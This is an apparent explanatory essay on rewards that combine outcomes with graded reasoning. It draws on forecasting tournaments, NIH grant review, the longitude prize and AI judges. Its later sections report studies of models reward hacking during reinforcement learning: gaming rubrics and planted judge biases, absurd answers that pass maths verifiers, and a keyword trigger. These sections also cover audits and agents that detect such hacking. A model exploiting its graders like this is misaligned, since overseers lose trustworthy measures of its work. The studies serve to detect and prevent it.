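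The forecasting ratings show that agreement among raters doesn't ensure that their ratings track accuracy. Ratings from pairs of raters correlated at only 0.33, but each rationale had about eleven ratings on average, so the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the averaged ratings at roughly 0.84. Noise among the raters therefore can't explain much of the ratings' weak correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts. The raters consistently rewarded qualities, such as length, that had little to do with that accuracy, so adding more raters with the same preferences would not help.

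Language models can also grade inconsistently. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed moderately well on the sixty markers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.59. But when GPT-4o scored each marker separately instead of all sixty together, only about 60% of its scores stayed the same. When asked only about misalignment between forecast and rationale, it found clear evidence in 497 of 500 rationales. Including the opposite marker on the same list had apparently prevented this.

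### Prediction with and without a reward

A grade can predict accuracy when people ignore it, then stop predicting accuracy once it affects their reward. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasters work out base rates and mention them in their rationales. Their accuracy averages 0.3 on a standardised scale where the overall average is 0. The other 60 average −0.2, so forecasters who mention base rates score 0.5 higher on average.

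The organisers then start paying people to mention base rates. Half of the 60 who hadn't mentioned them add a sentence about past cases after choosing their probability. Nobody's accuracy has changed, but the 70 people who now mention base rates average only 0.09, and the difference between them and the other 30 falls to 0.29. If all 60 added the sentence, everyone would get the same grade for base rates.

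Payment could also make the grade more informative. Some of the 60 might really look up the base rate and improve their forecasts. It might also lead forecasters to share good reasoning they would otherwise have kept to themselves, since many good forecasters barely explain themselves without a reward. In the full Good Judgment data, the phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times, and even after the researchers removed the shortest entries, half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

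Forecasters in the marker study were not rewarded for the markers and could not have written with them in mind, because the researchers devised them about a decade after the original tournament. The same is true of the automatic measures in the 2022 study, but some of the forecasters knew that their reasoning counted. In the fourth year, the project told some participants that it would judge them on how well their rationales followed its guidelines, and others that it would judge them on both this and accuracy. These groups account for 525 of the 1,948 forecaster-years in the working paper. The human ratings come from the same year, when such ratings counted towards some writers' scores. Neither study reports whether its correlations were weaker for those writers.

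In the project's one related comparison, forecasters ticked boxes to report which of its guidelines they had used. Those who ticked more were more accurate, and this relationship did not differ significantly between people judged on accuracy, on process or on both. But forecasters earned nothing for ticking boxes, and the raters could not see the ticks, so forecasters had little reason to exaggerate.

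In a randomised experiment from the same tournament, training in probability improved reasoning markers but barely changed accuracy. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who received the training with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. Even after adjusting for length, they scored higher on five markers, including statistical reasoning and use of facts. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 for the trained group and −0.13 for the untrained group.

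The study tested training rather than rewards, and the trained forecasters had no reason to fake anything. Training may also have helped in the first of the three seasons studied, although the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the correlations predict what a reward would achieve. If people can learn to write more like accurate forecasters without becoming more accurate, a reward for writing that way could produce the same result.

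## Grants and prizes judged on argument and on results

Science funders usually have to pay before they see results. *How Effective is Peer Review?* (Li, 2015) distinguishes "push" funding such as grants, which pays for work in advance, from "pull" funding such as patents, which rewards it afterwards. Pull funding encourages people to choose the projects with the most potential, but it neglects work that has no market. Push funding can support that work, but it depends on the funder's ability to judge from proposals which projects will succeed.

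### Ways of mixing the two

The most common way to judge both argument and results is to count past results as a reason to fund new work. For decades, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, considered the significance of the question, the approach, the innovation, the investigator and the research environment. The investigator's record was in effect an outcome score from earlier projects, which reviewers combined with their opinion of the new argument. They gave one overall score without using a formula, so the weight of the record could differ between reviewers.

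In 2025 the NIH changed its grant reviews, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers now give numerical scores for a project's importance and for its rigour and feasibility, but record only whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient. They can still take the team into account in their overall score.

Results count more directly when a grant is up for renewal. Scientists can compete for a few more years of funding, and reviewers can see what the first grant produced. Scientists who hope to renew therefore have a reason to produce results, even though the funder paid in advance.

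Milestone payments divide one reward into stages. The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back images. In 2015 the organisers paid five teams a total of $5.25 million for demonstrating technology such as landing and imaging systems. The contest ended in 2018 without a landing or a winner. The milestone payments kept some teams going and produced evidence of progress, but the organisers had to guess in advance which steps would lead to a landing.

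### Whether proposal scores predict results

Li and the economist Leila Agha tested how well the NIH chooses successful projects, using 137,215 grants it funded between 1980 and 2008. All were R01s, the agency's main grant for a single research project. Each had a percentile score that ranked the proposal against others the same committee had reviewed. Lower scores are better, and the funded grants averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2.

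The outcome measures were publications that acknowledged the grant within five years, citations to those publications up to 2013, and related patents. The table shows the difference in each measure associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

| Adjusted for | Citations | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Committee, year and NIH institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| The above and the applicant's publication record | −15.2% | −7.4% |
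| The above and career stage, past grants, institution and demographics | −14.8% | −7.3% |

The second row compares grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, so differences between fields or between old and new grants can't explain the relationship it shows. Controlling for everything on the applicant's CV reduced the citation figure by only about a quarter, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposal that they couldn't have learned from the track record. This matters for a blended reward because the grade for the argument added information beyond past outcomes.

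A score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% and about 14% fewer patents. The economist Lars Lefgren told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds anything worse and some of its institutes now fund only scores of around 10 or better. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with above-median citations and one without, someone choosing by score would pick the more successful grant about 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Among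 the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses have more similar findings than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues also found that each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. Ten points would mean 96 fewer, which is a lot for a group whose median was about 128. But citations varied so much between grants, with a standard deviation of about 600, that the score was nearly useless for predicting how many any particular grant would produce. An agency that funds thousands of projects can still benefit from a small average difference, but the decision is close to random for an applicant who scores 12 when the cutoff is 10.

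The two studies also compared different ranges of scores. Li and Agha included grants with scores worse than 40, which would not be funded under today's budgets, and this wider range meant there were more differences between grants for the scores to reflect. Fang and colleagues had no award dates with which to adjust the citation counts. They suggest that changing citation habits, and budget cuts for some of the lower-scored grants, may account for part of the correlation that remained. The comparisons within committees and years address the changing citation habits but not the budget cuts.

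Neither analysis had data on what rejected proposals would have produced, and leaving them out makes a useful score look worse. Suppose scores and results correlate at 0.19 across all applications, and both follow a bell curve. If the funder supports only the top fifth, the correlation among funded projects falls to about 0.09, roughly what Fang and colleagues found. Real citation counts don't follow a bell curve, so 0.19 is only an illustration, but it is close to the correlation between the marker score and the accuracy of single forecasts.

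Following the rejected applicants would not solve the problem, because funding affects what people produce. A scientist who is denied a grant may publish less for lack of staff, which would make the reviewers look right whatever the merit of the proposal. The poorly scored projects that get funded aren't representative either. About 1% of the grants in the sample had scores worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff had presumably made exceptions for projects they had other reasons to believe in.

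Among funded grants, scores were most informative at the very top and did little to identify projects that led to rarely cited papers. With forecasting rationales, by contrast, grades were better at finding the worst work than the best. Selection may also explain this difference, because the weakest proposals had already been excluded from the funded group.

Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and funders then choose among them at random or according to their own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A funder could also use a lottery to find out whether scores predict anything, by drawing projects at random from a wide range of scores.

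### How far reviewers agree

Predictions are weak partly because reviewers disagree about the same proposal. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, 16 of which the NIH had funded at the first attempt and nine after revision. The intraclass correlation was 0, meaning that two reviewers' ratings of one application differed about as much as ratings of two different applications. The reviewers also disagreed on how many strengths and weaknesses justified a given rating.

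Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that zero agreement doesn't show the ratings were arbitrary, because the sample consisted of applications good enough to win funding eventually. Using real reviews of the full range of applications, they estimated agreement above 0.6. When they looked only at the best applications, the estimate often fell to zero. So reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones and still be unable to rank the good ones, and a funder with little money needs that ranking.

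*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that, with a hypothetical funding cutoff, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Greater expertise made no difference. Part of that gap arises because "fair" and "deficient" ratings both fall below the cutoff, while "excellent" and "good" ratings fall on opposite sides of it.

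Agreement also varies between funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very good agreement among reviewers for an EU research programme, both before and after they discussed each proposal. The reasons for these differences are hard to identify. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another explained disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects were small.

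### The longitude prize

Sponsors of prizes avoid much of this difficulty by waiting for a result. But they may still want an explanation after getting the result, and the classic case is the British government's prize for finding longitude at sea.

The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. Half of the reward was due once the commissioners agreed that the method would protect ships within 80 miles of dangerous coasts, and the rest after a voyage from Great Britain to the West Indies to test its accuracy. The Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", without specifying how to judge this. The commissioners could also spend up to £2,000 on grants for promising experiments.

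One approach was to carry an accurate clock. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at a home port can work out the ship's longitude relative to the port. A clock error of two minutes over the whole voyage puts the longitude off by half a degree.

John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the longitude problem with the commissioners' support. In 1737 they promised £500 for his second sea clock, half immediately and half on delivery. In 1761 his son William took Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, to Jamaica aboard HMS *Deptford*. By the Harrisons' calculation, it was wrong by about five seconds on arrival, equivalent to a position error of little more than a mile.

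The commissioners didn't accept this as proof. They doubted the recorded longitude of Jamaica, and the Harrisons had not properly declared the watch's rate beforehand. Every watch gains or loses a little time each day, and a navigator corrects for this rate. If the inventor can choose the correction after the voyage, even a poor watch may appear accurate.

The second trial removed both objections. William stated the expected rate in advance, and astronomers travelled to Barbados to establish its longitude from the moons of Jupiter. HMS *Tartar* arrived in May 1764 after nearly seven weeks. The watch was off by about 39 seconds, or just under 10 miles, which was within the 30-mile limit for the full £20,000.

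Parliament then added conditions in an Act of 1765. Harrison would get the first £10,000 after he explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers, and the second £10,000 after further watches of the same kind also met the standard. He explained H4 to a panel of watchmakers and scholars that August and received £7,500 in October, which with earlier payments made up the first £10,000.

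The other half caused years of argument. The commissioners had the watchmaker Larcum Kendall build a copy of H4, which performed well on James Cook's second voyage, but they still wanted Harrison to make two more himself. Harrison, by then in his seventies, finished one. After George III had it tested and took up his case, Parliament granted Harrison £8,750 in 1773, though he never met the commissioners' terms for the second half.

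The commissioners had good reasons for wanting more than a result. Two voyages showed that one watch worked, but a navy needs hundreds, and nobody knew whether another craftsman could make one. The panel checked that Harrison's explanation was complete, not that it was elegant. The demand for copies then tested whether other people could follow his method, which is itself a kind of result. But the commissioners spelled out these requirements too late. Harrison had built and tested H4 under an Act that set an accuracy threshold and a vague standard of usefulness, and he learned what "useful" required only after the watch had met the threshold.

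### Prizes for changing minds, and prizes for scores

Some modern prizes have been offered for argument alone. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The fund first published its own estimates, which were a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 15% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe through loss of human control. The largest prizes were for arguments that moved these figures past thresholds announced in advance. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the deadline, and the prizes went unpaid.

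Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023 and paid a total of $225,000 for six essays. A panel of its staff judged how much each essay informed their thinking, whether by changing a panelist's probability, clarifying a concept, or identifying what a disagreement depended on. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and to one arguing that human evolution is poor evidence for a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

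Both contests set w at 0 in the formula for a blended reward, which was hard to avoid because the questions could take decades to resolve. But when writers are rewarded for moving the judges' probability and that probability is already right, the writer who misleads the judges most earns the most. The Future Fund's thresholds made this problem worse than Open Philanthropy's broader standard did, which could reward an essay that didn't change the panel's probability.

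A sponsor willing to wait could pay for how much an essay improves a judge's forecast instead of how far it moves the forecast. Suppose an essay lowers a judge's probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the judge's Brier score improves by 0.03, and if it does, the score worsens by 0.17. Paying in proportion to the improvement would discourage essays that persuade people of false things, but the writer might not be paid until 2043.

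The ARC Prize can pay for results without waiting because a computer can check the answers to its puzzles immediately. It began in 2024 with ARC-AGI, a test in which an AI system has to infer the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The competition offered a grand prize of $600,000 to the first eligible entry to reach 85%, but none did. It also awarded $50,000 for the best scores and $75,000 for the best papers.

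Teams had to publish their code to win. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish, so first place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Harrison faced a similar requirement, but these contestants knew about theirs when they entered.

The 2025 contest used a harder set of puzzles. The top score, about 24%, won $25,000. The top paper won $50,000, although its method scored only about 8%. It described a network with 7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that improved its answer through repeated passes. Separate pots let the organisers reward both the best score and the best idea. If they had added scores and paper grades together, they would have had to decide how many percentage points the idea was worth. The separation wasn't total, since accuracy was also one of the criteria for judging papers.

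The contest's winner was also not necessarily the best system available, because entries had to run without internet access, which excluded the leading commercial models. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer version built from interactive games, every leading model scored below 1% at launch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since matched human efficiency, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and R&D World reports that it scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. A prize for scores alone would have favoured a system like this, whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

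### AI models as judges of research proposals

If AI models could grade proposals well, funders could afford many more reviews, and developers could use the grades to train models to do research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models grade proposals for AI safety research, where it is often hard to say what a successful result would be. In the test, a model has to identify which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

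Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which talking could fix. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

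For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the choices 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance.

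Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was only 60%, so it must have disagreed with them on most of the 18 pairs that shared a question.

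The 77% figure for humans also needs some caution. It applies to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference, and most funding decisions are harder. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals before any discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Since nobody carried out the proposals, the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and the NIH evidence shows that such opinions can be only loosely related to results.

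Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of working independently.

Models do much better when experiments, rather than opinions, decide the score. *TasteVal* (2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how efficiently it designs experiments and learns from them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power, a 2.3-fold advantage, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. *TasteVal* does not measure the separate skill of choosing which problem deserves attention. Its tasks also produce results that a model can use to correct its judgment as it works, whereas a judge of proposals has only the argument.

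## How judges err and how those errors are exploited

Judges' errors are partly random and partly shared. Averaging over many judges reduces the random errors but not a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, which pushes most grades in the same direction.

Suppose judges grade rationales out of 10. Each judge is typically off by 2 points at random, and all of them unknowingly add 1 point to long rationales. Averaging 16 judges cuts the random error to 2/√16 = 0.5 points, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.2. The extra point for length stays at 1 however many judges there are. Writers can also learn to earn that point by writing longer rationales, but they can't exploit random errors this way.

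### Knowing the outcome

The most damaging bias for a blended reward is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to go ahead with an operation on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, a success raised the rating by 0.70.

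Judging decisions by their results is often sensible because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result can be a clue that the decision-maker overlooked something the judge can't see. They tried to rule this out by giving the students all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In a later experiment, they used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if the gambler won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice of the certain $200 lower if the gamble would have paid off.

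The researchers asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count. Tournament organizers therefore can't expect judges to ignore a result unprompted, and asking them to may not be enough.

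A judge who knows the result counts the outcome twice, once in the outcome score and again in the reasoning grade. Let J₀ be the grade that the judge would have given without knowing the result, and suppose that knowing it adds bO. Then

R = wO + (1 − w)(J₀ + bO) = [w + (1 − w)b]O + (1 − w)J₀.

The 1.10-point gap in the replication is about 18% of the 6-point range, which suggests a b of 0.18. An organiser who set w at 0.2 would then actually be multiplying the outcome score by 0.35. The estimate of b comes from a single medical case, so it could be quite different for forecasts.

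The extra weight does the most harm when good reasoning is followed by an unlucky outcome. In the earlier example, where a 70% event doesn't happen, the careful forecast of 70% gets an outcome score of 0.51 and the careless forecast of 20% gets 0.96. Suppose a judge who doesn't know the result would grade their rationales 0.8 and 0.5. At w = 0.3, the careful forecaster gets the larger reward, 0.71 against 0.64. But if knowing the result leads the judge to lower the first grade by 0.09 and raise the second by 0.09, the careless forecaster gets more, 0.70 against 0.65.

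Judges of forecasts are probably also prone to hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. Baron and Hershey kept this bias out of their experiments by stating the probabilities. That isn't possible for a question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, because nobody knows the true probability.

### Names, new ideas and style

An author's name also sways reviewers. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known author's name.

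An author's name carries some information about past accuracy, but a blended reward already counts accuracy through the outcome score. If reputation also raises the reasoning grade, newcomers get lower grades for equally good reasoning.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to grant proposals at a research university, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. In a tournament, a bias against novelty would penalise forecasts that depart from the crowd for an unusual reason, which are the ones that add most when they are right.

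Style also affects judges' ratings. The people who rated forecasting rationales favoured length and barely penalised extreme confidence, and AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automated grading. In one of them, researchers trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased its responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the apparent improvement had been in the wording.

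### Grading blind, and what it costs

Judges who grade before the question resolves can't be influenced by the result. Removing names reduces bias towards prestigious forecasters, and Huber and colleagues call it a minimum requirement for unbiased review. Removing the probability makes it harder for judges to favour forecasts close to their own and helps preserve the incentive to report honest probabilities.

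Hiding the probability prevents the judge from checking whether it fits the rationale, and that check had the largest positive weight of the sixty reasoning markers. The probability is also hard to hide completely. A rationale that calls an event "almost certain" reveals it, and editing out every such phrase would remove part of the argument.

Grading before a question resolves takes more work. Judges have to read rationales for questions that the organisers may later cancel, and forecasters who update often may submit several rationales for the same question. If a question resolves the next day, there is hardly time to grade. Judges also lose the legitimate information in a result, which sometimes exposes a mistake that nobody could have spotted in the text.

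When developers train a model on past events, the AI judge's own training data may include the result, even if the prompt doesn't. They can use a judge whose training data ends before the event and give it no access to later news, but such a judge will usually be older and weaker.

### Training against a judge's errors

A model in training writes many thousands of responses and receives a reward for each, so it can find a bias in the judge that no one has noticed. People may submit only a few rationales and never learn what the judge scores highly.

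Random errors in those rewards mostly slow learning down, according to Gupta and Joshi. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right answers didn't. The model's score on a standard maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Right answers still earned the reward on the other 60% of questions, so on average training pushed the model in the right direction. However, a different model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions.

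Errors that a model can trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the checker accepted incorrect answers that used the keyword "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate one. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it because it gained too little.

### Misapplied rubrics and missing criteria

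A model can exploit either the judge's mistakes in applying a rubric or gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the responses but had no influence on training.

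To find misapplied criteria, every 25 training steps the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's grades kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its improvement by the end of training.

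The judges' most common mistake was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part. The judges also credited claims that a response had only implied, and passages that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Even a correctly applied rubric can reward worse answers if it omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the base model with the medical model trained by the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

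The rubrics' contents suggest a reason. About 90% of their weight was for things a response should include, such as particular facts or disclaimers, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. It is fairly easy to list what a good medical answer should mention, but impossible to list every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote longer responses containing more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not test whether a different balance of criteria would have prevented this.

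The verdict without rubrics may not have been the better one, because AI judges reached it too. The same trained model also kept improving on HealthBench, although that test uses rubrics as well. Still, a fall in factual correctness is a serious fault in medical answers. Rubrics for forecasting rationales could easily have the same gap, since it is easier to ask for a base rate and an opposing argument than to penalise irrelevant ones.

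### Which biases a model finds first

A real judge may have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. One judge graded responses with a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format.

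The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the point where the total reward had diverged from the rubric grade and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
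|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The model did not exploit the format bonus on health questions or the blessing bonus on instructions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature already tends to accompany good work. Training that rewards good work then makes the feature more common too, and the bonus for the feature reinforces it further. Self-praise tended to accompany poor work, so the model took much longer to learn to exploit it. The evidence is only six runs, but the pattern is worrying for reasoning grades. People who write rubrics choose features such as comparison classes because they accompany good reasoning,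 and a model may learn to fake those features soonest.

Exploits that were harder to produce also spread more slowly. When asked directly, the model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format spread slowly even when the researchers doubled the bonus.

Exploiting a judge's errors could leave a model worse than it was before training. Training on health questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

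In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They used AI judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers defined an answer's exposure as how often the model wrote it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. If a model writes 256 responses per training step, an answer that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge accepts it less often.

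The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the answer the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exposure does not predict what happens later, and in some runs an answer the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. If an absurd answer is the only one of eight responses to earn a reward, its advantage is +2.65. If six of the eight earn a reward, as might happen on an easy problem, each of those six gets only +0.58.

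These absurd answers appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, so the researchers added examples to its training data before reinforcement learning. In runs without the added examples, the model exploited nothing. The experiment therefore predicts which flaw comes first once a model has started to produce them, but gives little evidence of how often models start on their own.

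### What stronger judges, panels and audits can fix

Very small judges miss even simple faults. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine, using a judge to check whether the reasoning supported the chosen answer. Of the contradictions that a much larger model found, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters caught 21%, one with 1.5 billion caught 40% and one with 7 billion caught 94%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge led to simpler, more superficial reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that even the 7-billion-parameter judge may lack the legal or medical knowledge to tell real analysis from a plausible shortcut, but they did not measure how often it confuses the two.

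Giving a limited judge a narrower task may help. When the 7-billion-parameter judge looked for any error in the reasoning, 51.1% of the trained model's answers were both correct and consistent with the reasoning. That share was 56.0% in a training scheme built around checking only for contradictions.

A stronger judge prevents many mistakes in applying a rubric. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, it also reduced the decline in overall quality on science questions, judged without rubrics, from 1.65 points to 0.31. But the trained model still won only 37.6% of these rubric-free comparisons against the base model, so the gaps in the rubric remained.

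A judge can be highly accurate on a fixed test and still be easy to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges that were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. A judge may also reject fewer wrong answers as the model it grades gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% in this way.

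Panels reduce random error, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models together provide only about as much information as two independent judges. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges worth two implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an enormous panel would be worth only about 2.3 independent judges. A panel whose members all use the same incomplete rubric will also share its gaps.

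Audits add information that the judge doesn't have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that without such information, nobody can tell for certain from training records which accepted answers are wrong. If the judge accepts the same answers, the rewards and training records will be identical whether all of those answers are right or some are wrong.

They then trained a small model to replace digits using a set of rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In another version, they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to steer training away from errors. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they achieved by auditing every accepted answer.

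Someone who knows what good answers look like can still use training records to detect exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compared responses from different stages of training, without telling it which biases they had planted. The agent detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and in five of them it dated the start to within 16 steps. This is consistent with the proof because the agent used its own knowledge of what a good response should contain.

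Auditing was easy in the digit experiment because every answer was clearly right or wrong. Reasoning can't be checked that way, so the auditor has to be another judge, preferably one with more time and expertise who doesn't have to use the same rubric. The outcome score can't replace this second judge, because it stays the same when a forecaster pads a rationale to please the first judge without changing the probability.

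## How a graded term changes reports and effort

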